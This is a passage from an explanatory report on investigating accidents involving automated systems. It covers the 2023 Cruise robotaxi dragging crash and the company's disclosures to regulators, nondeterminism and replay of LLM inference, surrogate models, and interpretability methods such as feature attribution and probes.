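Both methods provide good evidence of how a system balances risks, but neither can establish what its designers intended. If a car fails to stop for a dummy at 60 km/h, its designers may have accepted this or may never have tested it. If the experiment was cheap and obvious, investigators can argue that the company should have known the result, but they need documents to show that it did.

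### What documents can prove

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong with a system, how serious and likely each failure is, and what the designers did about it. If an entry written before the accident describes the hazard that later injured someone, somebody at the company had thought of it. A missing entry is harder to interpret. It may mean that the analysis was careless and nobody weighed the risk, in which case there was no trade-off to recover.

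Companies also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. Since a safety case is meant to persuade, it's better evidence of what the company was prepared to claim than of what its engineers believed. Test results are a more reliable guide to what the engineers believed, particularly failed tests that the safety case leaves out.

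Change logs record who altered a setting, when, and often why. They can show, for example, that an engineer raised a braking threshold two weeks after a run of complaints about sudden stops. Messages between staff are often the most candid source, but one engineer's worry doesn't establish what the company decided. To prove that a company knowingly accepted a risk, an investigator would ideally have a test result that revealed the risk, a message showing that the person in charge had seen the result, and that person's approval of the release. Explanations written after an accident deserve less weight than any of these.

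### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. It stopped, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

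The empty taxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the taxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled. The taxi issued its first braking command a quarter of a second before it reached her, and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

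In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two investigations and criticised what the taxi did even before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. While she was crossing the taxi's lane, the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learning model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with a California law on protecting pedestrians in crosswalks. The software checked whether the woman or the Nissan would cross the taxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other, although its forecasts were consistent with such a collision.

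The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to that collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before contact, when she landed in the lane, would have been just enough to avoid her. Its view that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because people typically need more than a second to react.

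### Why the taxi pulled over

After an impact, Cruise's software chose a response based partly on what the car had hit and where. It treated any unidentified object as a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian. Exponent therefore found that the software's failure to classify the woman consistently did not affect the response.

The software got the location of the impact wrong because it relied on where it had tracked the object just before the collision. The woman was mostly blocked from view, and only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was visible to the lidar. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

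For a frontal impact, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For this side impact, it selected an "outermost lane stop", which meant pulling over to the edge of the road. It was already in the outermost lane, so staying still would have been enough, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane. The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove off with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph.

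A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The taxi stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Quinn Emanuel reports that it was otherwise programmed to travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) while looking for a place to stop.

Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. Apart from the map error, the taxi was therefore following its designers' rules, but with a wrong estimate of where the woman was.

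The pull-over rule was a trade-off. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Recalls Cars After Pedestrian Was Dragged*, Cruise told NHTSA that its cars pulled over after some crashes to minimise safety risks and disruption. This is reasonable because a car stopped in a lane at night can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise also had a less technical motive, since its cars had already caused friction with the city by obstructing traffic and emergency crews, as Koopman notes.

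An investigator might suspect that this friction influenced the rule, but would need documents to show it. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on what its criteria for pulling over were meant to do and how Cruise justified them. The public version of Exponent's report omits the details to protect confidential business information, so outsiders know what the rule did but not how Cruise weighed the risks.

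The threshold formula can still give a rough assessment of the rule, with staying put instead of braking as the cautious action. If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane, the car should move only when it is at least 99.9 per cent certain that nobody is underneath. That much certainty is hard to justify when the taxi had just hit something that its own rules treated as a person, in an area its lidar could barely see. The published text also mentions no allowance for an error in the impact location.

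Exponent itself says that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from a remote operator. Cruise's operators connected within about five seconds, but by then the taxi was pulling over.

The documents are much clearer about what Cruise decided after the crash. On 3 October, its engineers told senior managers that the taxi had dragged the woman, and the engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Quinn Emanuel reported that Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

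This is unusually good evidence of a trade-off because it includes a date, two named decision-makers and a hazard they knew about. It doesn't show what they knew on 1 October. To find out, an investigator would want to check whether Cruise had ever tested the software with a dummy lying in front of the car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere and filed a recall, which NHTSA records as affecting 950 vehicles. In the recall notice, Cruise acknowledged that pulling over could be the wrong response when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. Cruise said updated software would have kept the taxi stationary.

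### What Cruise told the regulators

At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise engineer posted in an internal chat that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees learned of this before that day's meetings with officials. Notes from preparation for the NHTSA meeting record a company lawyer's view that this was the "biggest issue candidly".

The staff nevertheless planned to play a 45-second video and wait for questions. The video kept cutting out, nobody mentioned the dragging, and the NHTSA officials did not see the whole recording until Cruise sent it that afternoon. NHTSA's rules require a written description of what happened before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first two reports left the dragging out. Cruise included it in the third, a month after the crash, once General Motors had pressed for it.

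The DMV says the video it saw on 3 October ended when the taxi first stopped. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full version over a poor connection, but a forensic examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. City officials watched the same video without interruption that afternoon, and one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. This suggests the recording was clear enough for people who could see all of it.

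Cruise also left the dragging out of its first call to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. In written answers on 19 October, Cruise said that the taxi had pulled over but not that it had dragged the woman, though the company attached the video. Its press staff kept telling journalists that the taxi had stopped immediately after hitting her, even after the staff knew this was false.

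Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Its timeline is probably reliable, because the firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors.

The Quinn report's conclusion about intent should be read with more caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Some employees also recalled hearing that a colleague was relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

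According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff. The Justice Department was also investigating. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

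### Trade-offs that nobody wrote down

Cruise's pull-over rule existed in software and design documents, though the public can't read them. Cruise's system predicted the woman's path with a deep neural network. There may be no line of code that specifies how much room such a model tends to leave for a pedestrian who hesitates, because that depends on the data and the training procedure.

Suppose a developer trains a network to imitate recorded human driving, and one recording in 10,000 contains an emergency stop. Training reduces the average error, and getting that one recording right barely lowers it. The finished car therefore drives smoothly in ordinary traffic but is slow to brake in an emergency. This trade-off results from the developer's choice of recordings and measure of error, even though nobody decided that emergencies mattered less. An investigator can ask for records of both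 choices.

In reinforcement learning, the developer lets the system practise, usually in a simulator, and scores the results. This score, called the reward, includes a trade-off. If the system earns 1 point for each second saved and loses 1,000 for a collision, it gains on average by saving a second whenever the added risk of collision is below 1 in 1,000. The developer may never have calculated this threshold, and the trained system may not follow it. For example, if the system rarely encountered cyclists in the simulator, it may not have learned how likely it is to hit them.

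Behavioural tests can recover the trade-off that a system makes in practice. For example, investigators can use a simulator to give a car the choice between overtaking a cyclist at once and waiting behind for 4 seconds. If the car overtakes when it can leave a gap of 1.2 metres but waits when it can leave only 0.9 metres, it treats the narrower pass as worse than a 4-second delay. If it makes the narrower pass when the wait is 10 seconds, it treats that pass as equivalent to a delay of between 4 and 10 seconds. Repeating the test with pedestrians, in darkness or at higher speeds shows whether the car accepts more risk for some people than for others.

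Inverse reinforcement learning automates this kind of reasoning. Given many observed choices, it searches for the weights that would make those choices the best available. Researchers have used it to learn driving styles from human drivers, and an investigator could apply it to an automated car.

The method never recovers a unique set of weights, because doubling every weight leaves every choice unchanged. It can recover only the ratios between weights, and quite different cost functions may fit the same set of tests. In practice, a fault in perception can also look like a fault in the system's priorities. A car that passes a cyclist at 0.9 metres may put little weight on the gap, or it may have measured the gap as 1.2 metres. Investigators can easily tell which happened only if the car logged its estimate of the distance.

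Test results can also be evidence of what the developer knew. If the developer ran the cyclist test before release and saw the 0.9-metre passes, it knew about the trade-off, even though nobody had designed it. If the developer never ran the test, investigators can show how the car balances delay against danger, but they can't conclude that anyone intended that balance.

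## Can the decision be run again?

Tests can show how a system usually behaves, but investigators also have to explain what it did on one occasion. The most direct method is a replay, which means running the same version of the system on the recorded inputs of the accident. If the failure happens again, investigators can change one thing at a time to find out what it depended on. Uber's rerun after the Tempe crash used a newer version of the company's software, so it was not a replay in this sense.

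### What a faithful replay needs

| Needed | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Investigators test a different system, and a later fix may hide the fault |
| Raw inputs | The network gets a compressed or partial copy and may react differently |
| Internal state | A car's tracker starts with no history, or an assistant lacks the earlier conversation |
| Configuration | A different threshold, instruction or setting changes the output |
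| Random seed | Random choices come out differently |
| Hardware and its software | Small rounding differences tip close decisions |
| Outside data | Maps, documents, search results or even the date have changed |

Few accident records contain everything needed to run the decision again. The thumbnail images from the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia, for example, would be little use for a network that takes full camera frames as input. Investigators can also easily overlook the software's internal state. If a replay of the Tempe crash began two seconds before impact, the software would have no earlier detections of Herzberg to discard, so investigators could miss the fault. They have to start the replay early enough for the software to rebuild its state, or load a saved copy of it.

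A model's name in a log doesn't show how the model was configured. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 16 per cent of the model's requests in the worst hour, and users got poorer answers. An investigator who replayed one of those requests on a correctly configured server would probably have found nothing wrong.

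Outside data can mislead even specialists. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared language models' answers on different graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models. One model's template inserted the current date into its instructions. When a series of tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of prompts got different answers on different chips. Without the date change, none would have. The differences looked like a hardware effect until the researchers fixed the date.

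Investigators can't replace a missing model by training it again. Schneider and Breitinger point out that even the same data and code are unlikely to produce an identical model, because training starts from random weights, takes the examples in random order and runs on hardware that may give different results each time.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Running the same question twice can therefore produce different answers.

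Investigators can remove this randomness by setting the "temperature", which controls how much the choice varies, to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token. Or they can reuse the original seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, but this works only if the software ties the seed to the individual request. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, added such a seed.

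Answers can still vary at temperature zero because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 but stores 1,000, so the 4 is lost. Now suppose it has to add 1,000 and seven 4s. The exact total is 1,028.

- If it adds them one at a time from the left, it loses every 4 and gets 1,000.
- If it adds each half of the list separately, the first half comes to 1,000 and the second to 16. Together they make 1,016, which it stores as 1,020.

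If this total is one token's score and another token scores 1,010, the order of addition determines which token the model writes. Real chips keep more digits and the differences are far smaller, so this happens only when two tokens are almost tied. But a long answer contains thousands of choices, and some of them may be that close.

A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs was that the many parts of a GPU finish their work in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, argues that this is mostly wrong, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data normally gets exactly the same result.

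The batch, the group of requests that a server processes together, changes from one run to the next. Its size partly determines the order in which kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, add numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processing units. If there is one sum to do, the kernel splits it in half so that both units have work. If there are four, it gives each unit whole sums. In the example above, a request that ran alone would get 1,020, and the same request on a busy server would get 1,000. The answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment, though not on what they wrote.

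### The Feynman experiment

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Its researchers gave the model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The researchers then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which keep the same order of addition regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical, which is strong evidence that the researchers had found the cause.

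The model reads its own text as it continues, so one changed token affects everything after it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no tokens in common at the same positions.

An investigator who compares a replayed answer with the original may therefore find two very different texts that diverged only because two tokens were almost equally probable at one point. She can instead feed the original text back to the model and read off the probability it assigns to each token. If the harmful step had a probability of 48 per cent, against 49 for a harmless one, the outcome was close to a coin toss. If it had 99 per cent, the model would almost certainly do the same again. This method requires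 access to the probabilities, which many providers don't offer.

### The cost of repeatable answers

Repeatability usually makes a system slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally and 42 to 55 seconds with batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent and recommended the repeatable setting mainly for debugging. Gond and colleagues found that a single user's request for a repeatable answer can slow everyone down. Their server produced 931 tokens a second with 11 ordinary requests, but only about 415 when one of the 11 had to be repeatable, because the whole batch then had to use the slower kernels.

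Newer designs reduce this slowdown. Gond's team let the server write quickly, then recheck its text in fixed-size blocks and redo any part that differs. Zhao and colleagues pad the empty places in a batch so that its size stays constant while the model writes, which gave 15 to 324 per cent more output than batch-invariant kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) claims that its system adds only about 1.8 per cent to the response time. These figures can't be ranked because they come from different models and chips, and each team measured its own system. But the slowdown is probably no longer a good reason to refuse repeatability in high-stakes uses.

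Investigators should also check that a "deterministic" setting actually produces identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested this setting in SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program. With one model, three of the four configurations they tried gave identical scores in every comparison. With another model, all four produced some mismatches, for example when the server processed a long prompt in pieces of a different size. Mismatched scores often leave the text unchanged, but they mean the replay is not exact. Their own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, though it guarantees nothing if the hardware or the compiler changes. Cooper's team have made the largest part of the calculation identical on three generations of Nvidia chips, so the hardware requirement may become easier to meet.

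The setting helps an investigation only if it was on when the harm occurred. If it was off, a deterministic replay gives the same answer every time, but that may not be the answer the user received.

A car's computer normally processes only that car's sensor data, so there are no other users to change the batch. Timing can still change the result. The modules run in parallel, and a delay of a few milliseconds may determine whether the planner uses the latest camera image or the one before. Investigators can reproduce the timing only if the log records when each module received its data.

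### What repeated runs can prove

When an exact replay is impossible, investigators can run the case many times and count the failures. If the failure has probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 300 runs produce no failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. This gives p ≈ 0.01, so the true rate is probably below about 1 per cent. For n runs without a failure, the limit is approximately 3/n.

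The same formula gives the number of runs needed to observe a rare failure. For a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs, (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 30,000, so investigators would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of observing it at least once. Yet a service that handles a million similar requests a day would produce about 100 such failures daily.

A small test can easily miss a rare output. In the Feynman experiment, eight of 1,000 runs gave the rarer birthplace. If the runs were independent, someone who ran the prompt 100 times would have had a 45 per cent chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it.

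However, the runs must be independent. In a deterministic system, 300 runs with the same seed all give the same result, so they can't be used to estimate the rate. Runs on one quiet server overnight may all have similar batch sizes. Investigators should vary the seed, the load and the server, ideally over the range that was possible at the time of the accident.

Reproducing the failure once is also weak evidence of how often it occurs. If it appears once in 300 runs, the best estimate of the failure rate is 0.33 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from less than 0.01 to about 1.8 per cent. A single reproduction does prove that the system can fail in this way, which may be all an investigator needs.

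### Why a failure to reproduce doesn't clear the system

Even with full access to its own models, Anthropic could not reproduce one of its 2025 faults in every model that the fault may have affected. A compiler bug sometimes caused the step that picks out the most probable tokens to return completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug's behaviour also changed with the operations that ran before or after that step and with whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

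The engineers confirmed the bug in one model, Claude Haiku 3.5. They never reproduced it in Sonnet 4, but they removed the faulty code there too as a precaution. That was sensible, since a failed replay may mean only that the investigators did not recreate the right conditions. Anthropic adds that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to users' conversations, so they often lacked the inputs they needed.

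How much a failed replay matters depends on the other evidence. If a reliable log records that the system issued the harmful command, failed replays don't cast doubt on that and only help investigators estimate how often to expect a repeat. If the only evidence is a screenshot from a user, and 30,000 varied runs never produce anything like it, investigators have reason to ask whether the screenshot is fake or they are testing the wrong version of the system.

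### Changing one thing at a time

In a counterfactual test, investigators first check that replaying the decision unchanged reproduces the failure. They then change one input or module, keep everything else the same and compare the outcomes.

In a modular car, investigators can correct the output of one module and pass it to the next. If the planner brakes properly when it receives a correct list of objects, the fault lies in perception or prediction. If it still fails to brake, the planner is faulty, though other modules may be too. With an end-to-end network, investigators can change the images, for example by removing the bicycle beside a pedestrian, but there is no list of objects to correct.

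If the system's behaviour varies between runs, investigators have to compare failure rates. Suppose a car fails to brake for a cyclist beside a parked van in 30 of 200 runs, each with slightly different sensor noise. With the van removed, the car fails in 4 of 200. The difference is much too large to be chance, so the van probably matters, but the car sometimes fails without it.

Such tests can mislead in two ways. First, the network may react to traces of the edit, such as a blurred patch where the bicycle used to be. Investigators can reduce this risk by making the same change in several ways. Second, a test can miss a cause if another cause is enough to produce the same result. In the Tempe crash, removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little, because the software's other rules also prevented hard braking. Anyone who tested only the delay might have concluded that it was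 harmless, so investigators also need to test plausible combinations of changes.

### What the other road users would have done

Recorded sensor data is valid only while the car behaves as it did in the accident. If the new version brakes a second earlier, the car falls behind its recorded position and the remaining images no longer match what its cameras would have captured. From then on, investigators need a simulator to generate the sensor data, the car's movement and the behaviour of other road users.

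The physics of braking is the easiest part to simulate accurately, because investigators can compare it with track tests. Camera and radar data are harder to simulate, and a network may detect a pedestrian in a clean simulated scene that it would miss on a real wet road at night. A good check is to simulate the accident as it happened and compare the result with the car's records. If the simulator can't reproduce the real crash, its results for an alternative scenario are unreliable, though passing this check doesn't prove that those results are right.

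The hardest part is predicting how other people would have reacted. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) starts from a crash and lets the automated car act differently, while the other vehicle follows a predetermined path. This makes tests easy to compare, but the other driver never brakes or swerves in response to the automated car. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash has a similar weakness. In most of its runs, Herzberg walked out of the car's path because the car slowed down, but a real pedestrian might have stopped when she noticed the car.

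Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, 25 metres apart, and the car in front brakes as hard as it can. If the car behind brakes equally hard, the gap shrinks by the distance it covers before its driver reacts. With a reaction time of 1 second, that distance is 20 metres and the cars stop 5 metres apart, but with 1.5 seconds it is 30 metres and they collide. An investigator who wants to know whether earlier braking would have caused a rear-end crash can therefore get either answer from the same simulator, depending on the reaction time she assumes. She should run a realistic range of reaction times and report how the result changes.

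*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, a program that generates crashes in which simulated drivers form an intention, notice the danger and respond. The researchers compared its output with real crashes. Real drivers braked harder as the collision approached, and so did CrashSim's. In two rival programs, the drivers mostly kept accelerating. Investigators who used those programs would probably underestimate how often another driver would have helped avoid the crash. But matching the average of many crashes doesn't show how one particular driver would have reacted.

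Other researchers rebuild actual crashes from official reports. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) turned crash reports held by NHTSA into 52 simulations on digital copies of the real road layouts. A language model inferred each vehicle's initial state from the shape of the road and the reported manoeuvres. The simulations are fine for testing new cars in realistic situations, but an inferred speed is not evidence of how fast somebody was driving. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), two assessors rated on a four-point scale how closely simulated crashes matched the original reports. The same caution applies there, because a scene can match a police sketch and still have the wrong speeds.

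Researchers also need a rule for deciding whether a simulated collision was avoidable. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) counts it as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before impact, the car had at least 5 metres of space to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 metres ahead, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h, the space ahead would have to exceed about 16.3 metres. The rule allows no time for the software to detect the hazard, and the paper presents it only as a rough measure of how useful a simulated failure is for further analysis. In a real case, an investigator would need to add that time and check whether the space to the side was safe to use.

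### When the original model is gone

The model version attestation that Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose would at least reveal that a provider had updated or retired the model before the investigation began. When the system answers, the provider's software could hash the weights, the configuration and the retrieved documents, add the time and server details, and sign the result. An investigator could later check whether the model she receives has the same hashes.

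The software that issues receipts has to measure what is actually running, and somebody outside the company should be able to test that software. Anthropic took weeks to discover that it was sending requests to the wrong servers, and receipts that listed the intended configuration would have repeated the mistake. Attestation also doesn't preserve the old weights or a way to run them, so the provider must keep both. Storing the weights is cheap compared with training a model, but maintaining old software and hardware for years is more of a burden.

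If the original is gone, investigators can build a surrogate, a model that imitates it. They train the surrogate on recorded inputs and outputs, then run their tests on it. Schneider and Breitinger note that these records are more useful for this than the original training data because they contain the decisions the system actually made, including its mistakes, rather than only those it was supposed to learn. For a mass-produced device such as a drone, investigators may be able to buy another of the same type instead, though its software may differ.

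How far investigators can trust a surrogate depends on how well it matches the original in situations like the accident. Suppose it agrees with the original in 1,900 (95 per cent) of 2,000 recorded decisions that the investigators kept out of its training. If only 20 of those decisions resemble the accident and it agrees in 14 of them, the relevant figure is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 46 to 88. A report that gave only the overall figure would seriously overstate the evidence.

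Investigators can also train several surrogates and compare them. If the surrogates disagree about the accident, investigators can't safely draw a conclusion from any one of them. Agreement makes a finding somewhat stronger, but the surrogates were all trained on the same records and may share the same gaps. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list the uncertainty of surrogate findings as an open problem, since there is no accepted way to calculate how likely such a finding is to hold for the original system.

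## Can the inside of a neural network show why it acted?

Rerunning a decision with a changed input can show that a bicycle or a parked van affected it, but not where in the network the failure arose. An investigator who has the weights and the recorded input can also measure the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes between the image and the command. Researchers have developed several promising methods for interpreting these numbers, but most of the evidence for the methods comes from laboratory tests, and investigators can easily draw stronger conclusions than the methods support.

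Suppose a car with an end-to-end driving network hits a cyclist without braking. An investigator might make any of these claims about the information that a cyclist was ahead:

- It was present in the input, because the cyclist was visible in the camera images.
- The network represented it, so some activations depended on whether a cyclist was there.
- It changed the output, so the command would have been different without it.

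A neural network processes an image in successive stages called layers. It can fail to detect a cyclist in a clear image because it loses the information in its early layers. It can also detect the cyclist and carry the information through to the last layer without it affecting the brakes.

To prove that information in a neural network affected its output, investigators have to alter the input image or the network's activations and check whether the output changes. Other methods give only indirect evidence.

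| Method | What the investigator needs, besides the recorded input | What comes out | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | The weights, or many runs of the network | A score for each part of the input | Which parts the output was sensitive to |
| Probe | The weights and labelled recordings | An estimate of whether a hazard was there | The network represented the hazard |
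| Activation intervention | The weights and usually a second input | The change in the output | A part of the network changed the output |
| Attribution graph | The weights and a simplified copy of the model | A diagram of likely steps | A hypothesis to test by intervention |
| Influence function | The weights and the training data | A ranking of training examples | Where a tendency may have come from |

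### Feature attribution

The simplest form of feature attribution is occlusion. The investigator covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this for every patch gives a heat map. Occlusion is a counterfactual test, so it gives evidence about which patches affected the output, but the grey square itself may cause some of the change.

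Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. They need far fewer runs, but they require the weights. They also fail when the output is already near its maximum, because a small change to any pixel then makes no difference. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over a series of inputs, from a baseline such as a black image up to the recorded one:

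score of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here f is the network's output, x is the recorded input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the recorded input.

Suppose a tiny network controls a car's brakes using two numbers, the camera's evidence of an obstacle (c) and the radar's (r). Its braking command is c + r, capped at 1. In the recording, c is 0.9 and r is 0.6, so the command is 1 and the car brakes fully.

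| Method | Camera score | Radar score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The gradients are zero because the sum is already above 1. The occlusion scores are the drops in the command from 1, to 0.6 without the camera and to 0.9 without the radar. The sum reaches 1 two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the actual input, so the average gradient is 2/3 and the integrated gradients scores are 0.9 × 2/3 for the camera and 0.6 × 2/3 for the radar.

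These calculations are all free of errors, but an expert witness could choose among them to argue that the radar contributed nothing, one-fifth of the total, or two-fifths.

The scores also depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0 because x − b is 0. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes could therefore get a very low score even if the network's decision depended on her.

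### Tests of heat maps

A heat map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues devised two tests for this. In one, they replaced the weights of a trained image-recognition network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. A heat map that reflects what the network has learned should change. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it got over 95 per cent of them right, which it could do only by memorising. Heat maps that reflect what the network has learned should then differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

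Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. Anyone judging by eye would probably have accepted the map. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

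A heat map that outlines a cyclist may reflect only the cyclist's sharp edges. But a method that fails sanity checks isn't always unreliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. Its tests used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, and both plain and guided backpropagation passed. Investigators could run the same checks on the network involved in the accident, using similar scenes.

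Explanation methods that pass can still contradict each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news sentences, they took the 11 words that each method scored highest. In most comparisons between two methods, fewer than one in ten of these words held the same rank in both lists.

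On images, two methods that score whole regions, LIME and KernelSHAP, ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But two gradient methods that score single pixels, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

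Explanation methods can disagree without all being wrong, because they measure different things, as in the braking example. But an investigator who includes only one heat map in a report should explain the choice. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement during training. If a developer had trained the network to make the methods agree, investigators could no longer treat that agreement as independent support for an explanation.

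### When the manufacturer supplies the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that explanations produced after a decision are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposing interests. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan, for example, wants an explanation that nobody can contest, whereas engineers debugging their own model want an accurate one. Accident investigations often involve opposing interests too. A manufacturer could try several explanation methods and settings, then hand over the result that suits it best, without falsifying anything.

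Their experiments with tables of data show how much freedom the provider has. For one person's predicted income, one method gave a large score to the first of 12 variables, while another gave the highest score to the ninth. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but the explanations differed even for a patient for whom both models made the same prediction. On breast cancer data, the explanations for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same classifier trained on random labels.

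Bordt and colleagues recommend that an examiner who can query the system should ignore the company's explanations and test the system's decisions directly. This is good advice, but such tests can't show where in the network the information was lost. Investigators who need to know where should choose the method, baseline and settings before seeing any results, and run the analysis themselves.

The paper also argues that a complicated network has no unique "true reason" for a decision. This is convincing when applied to dividing credit among inputs. But investigators can test whether the car would have braked if one activation had been different, and the answer is usually definite.

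### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the scene from the network's activations. To find out whether a network represented a cyclist, investigators would run recordings with and without cyclists through the network and save the activations of one layer. They would train the probe on the activations from most of the recordings, test its accuracy on the rest, and then apply it to the activations from the accident.

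Probes are usually linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. This limits how much recognition they can do themselves. A more powerful probe might learn to find cyclists in activations that are little more than a scrambled copy of the image, which would prove only that the cyclist was present in the input.

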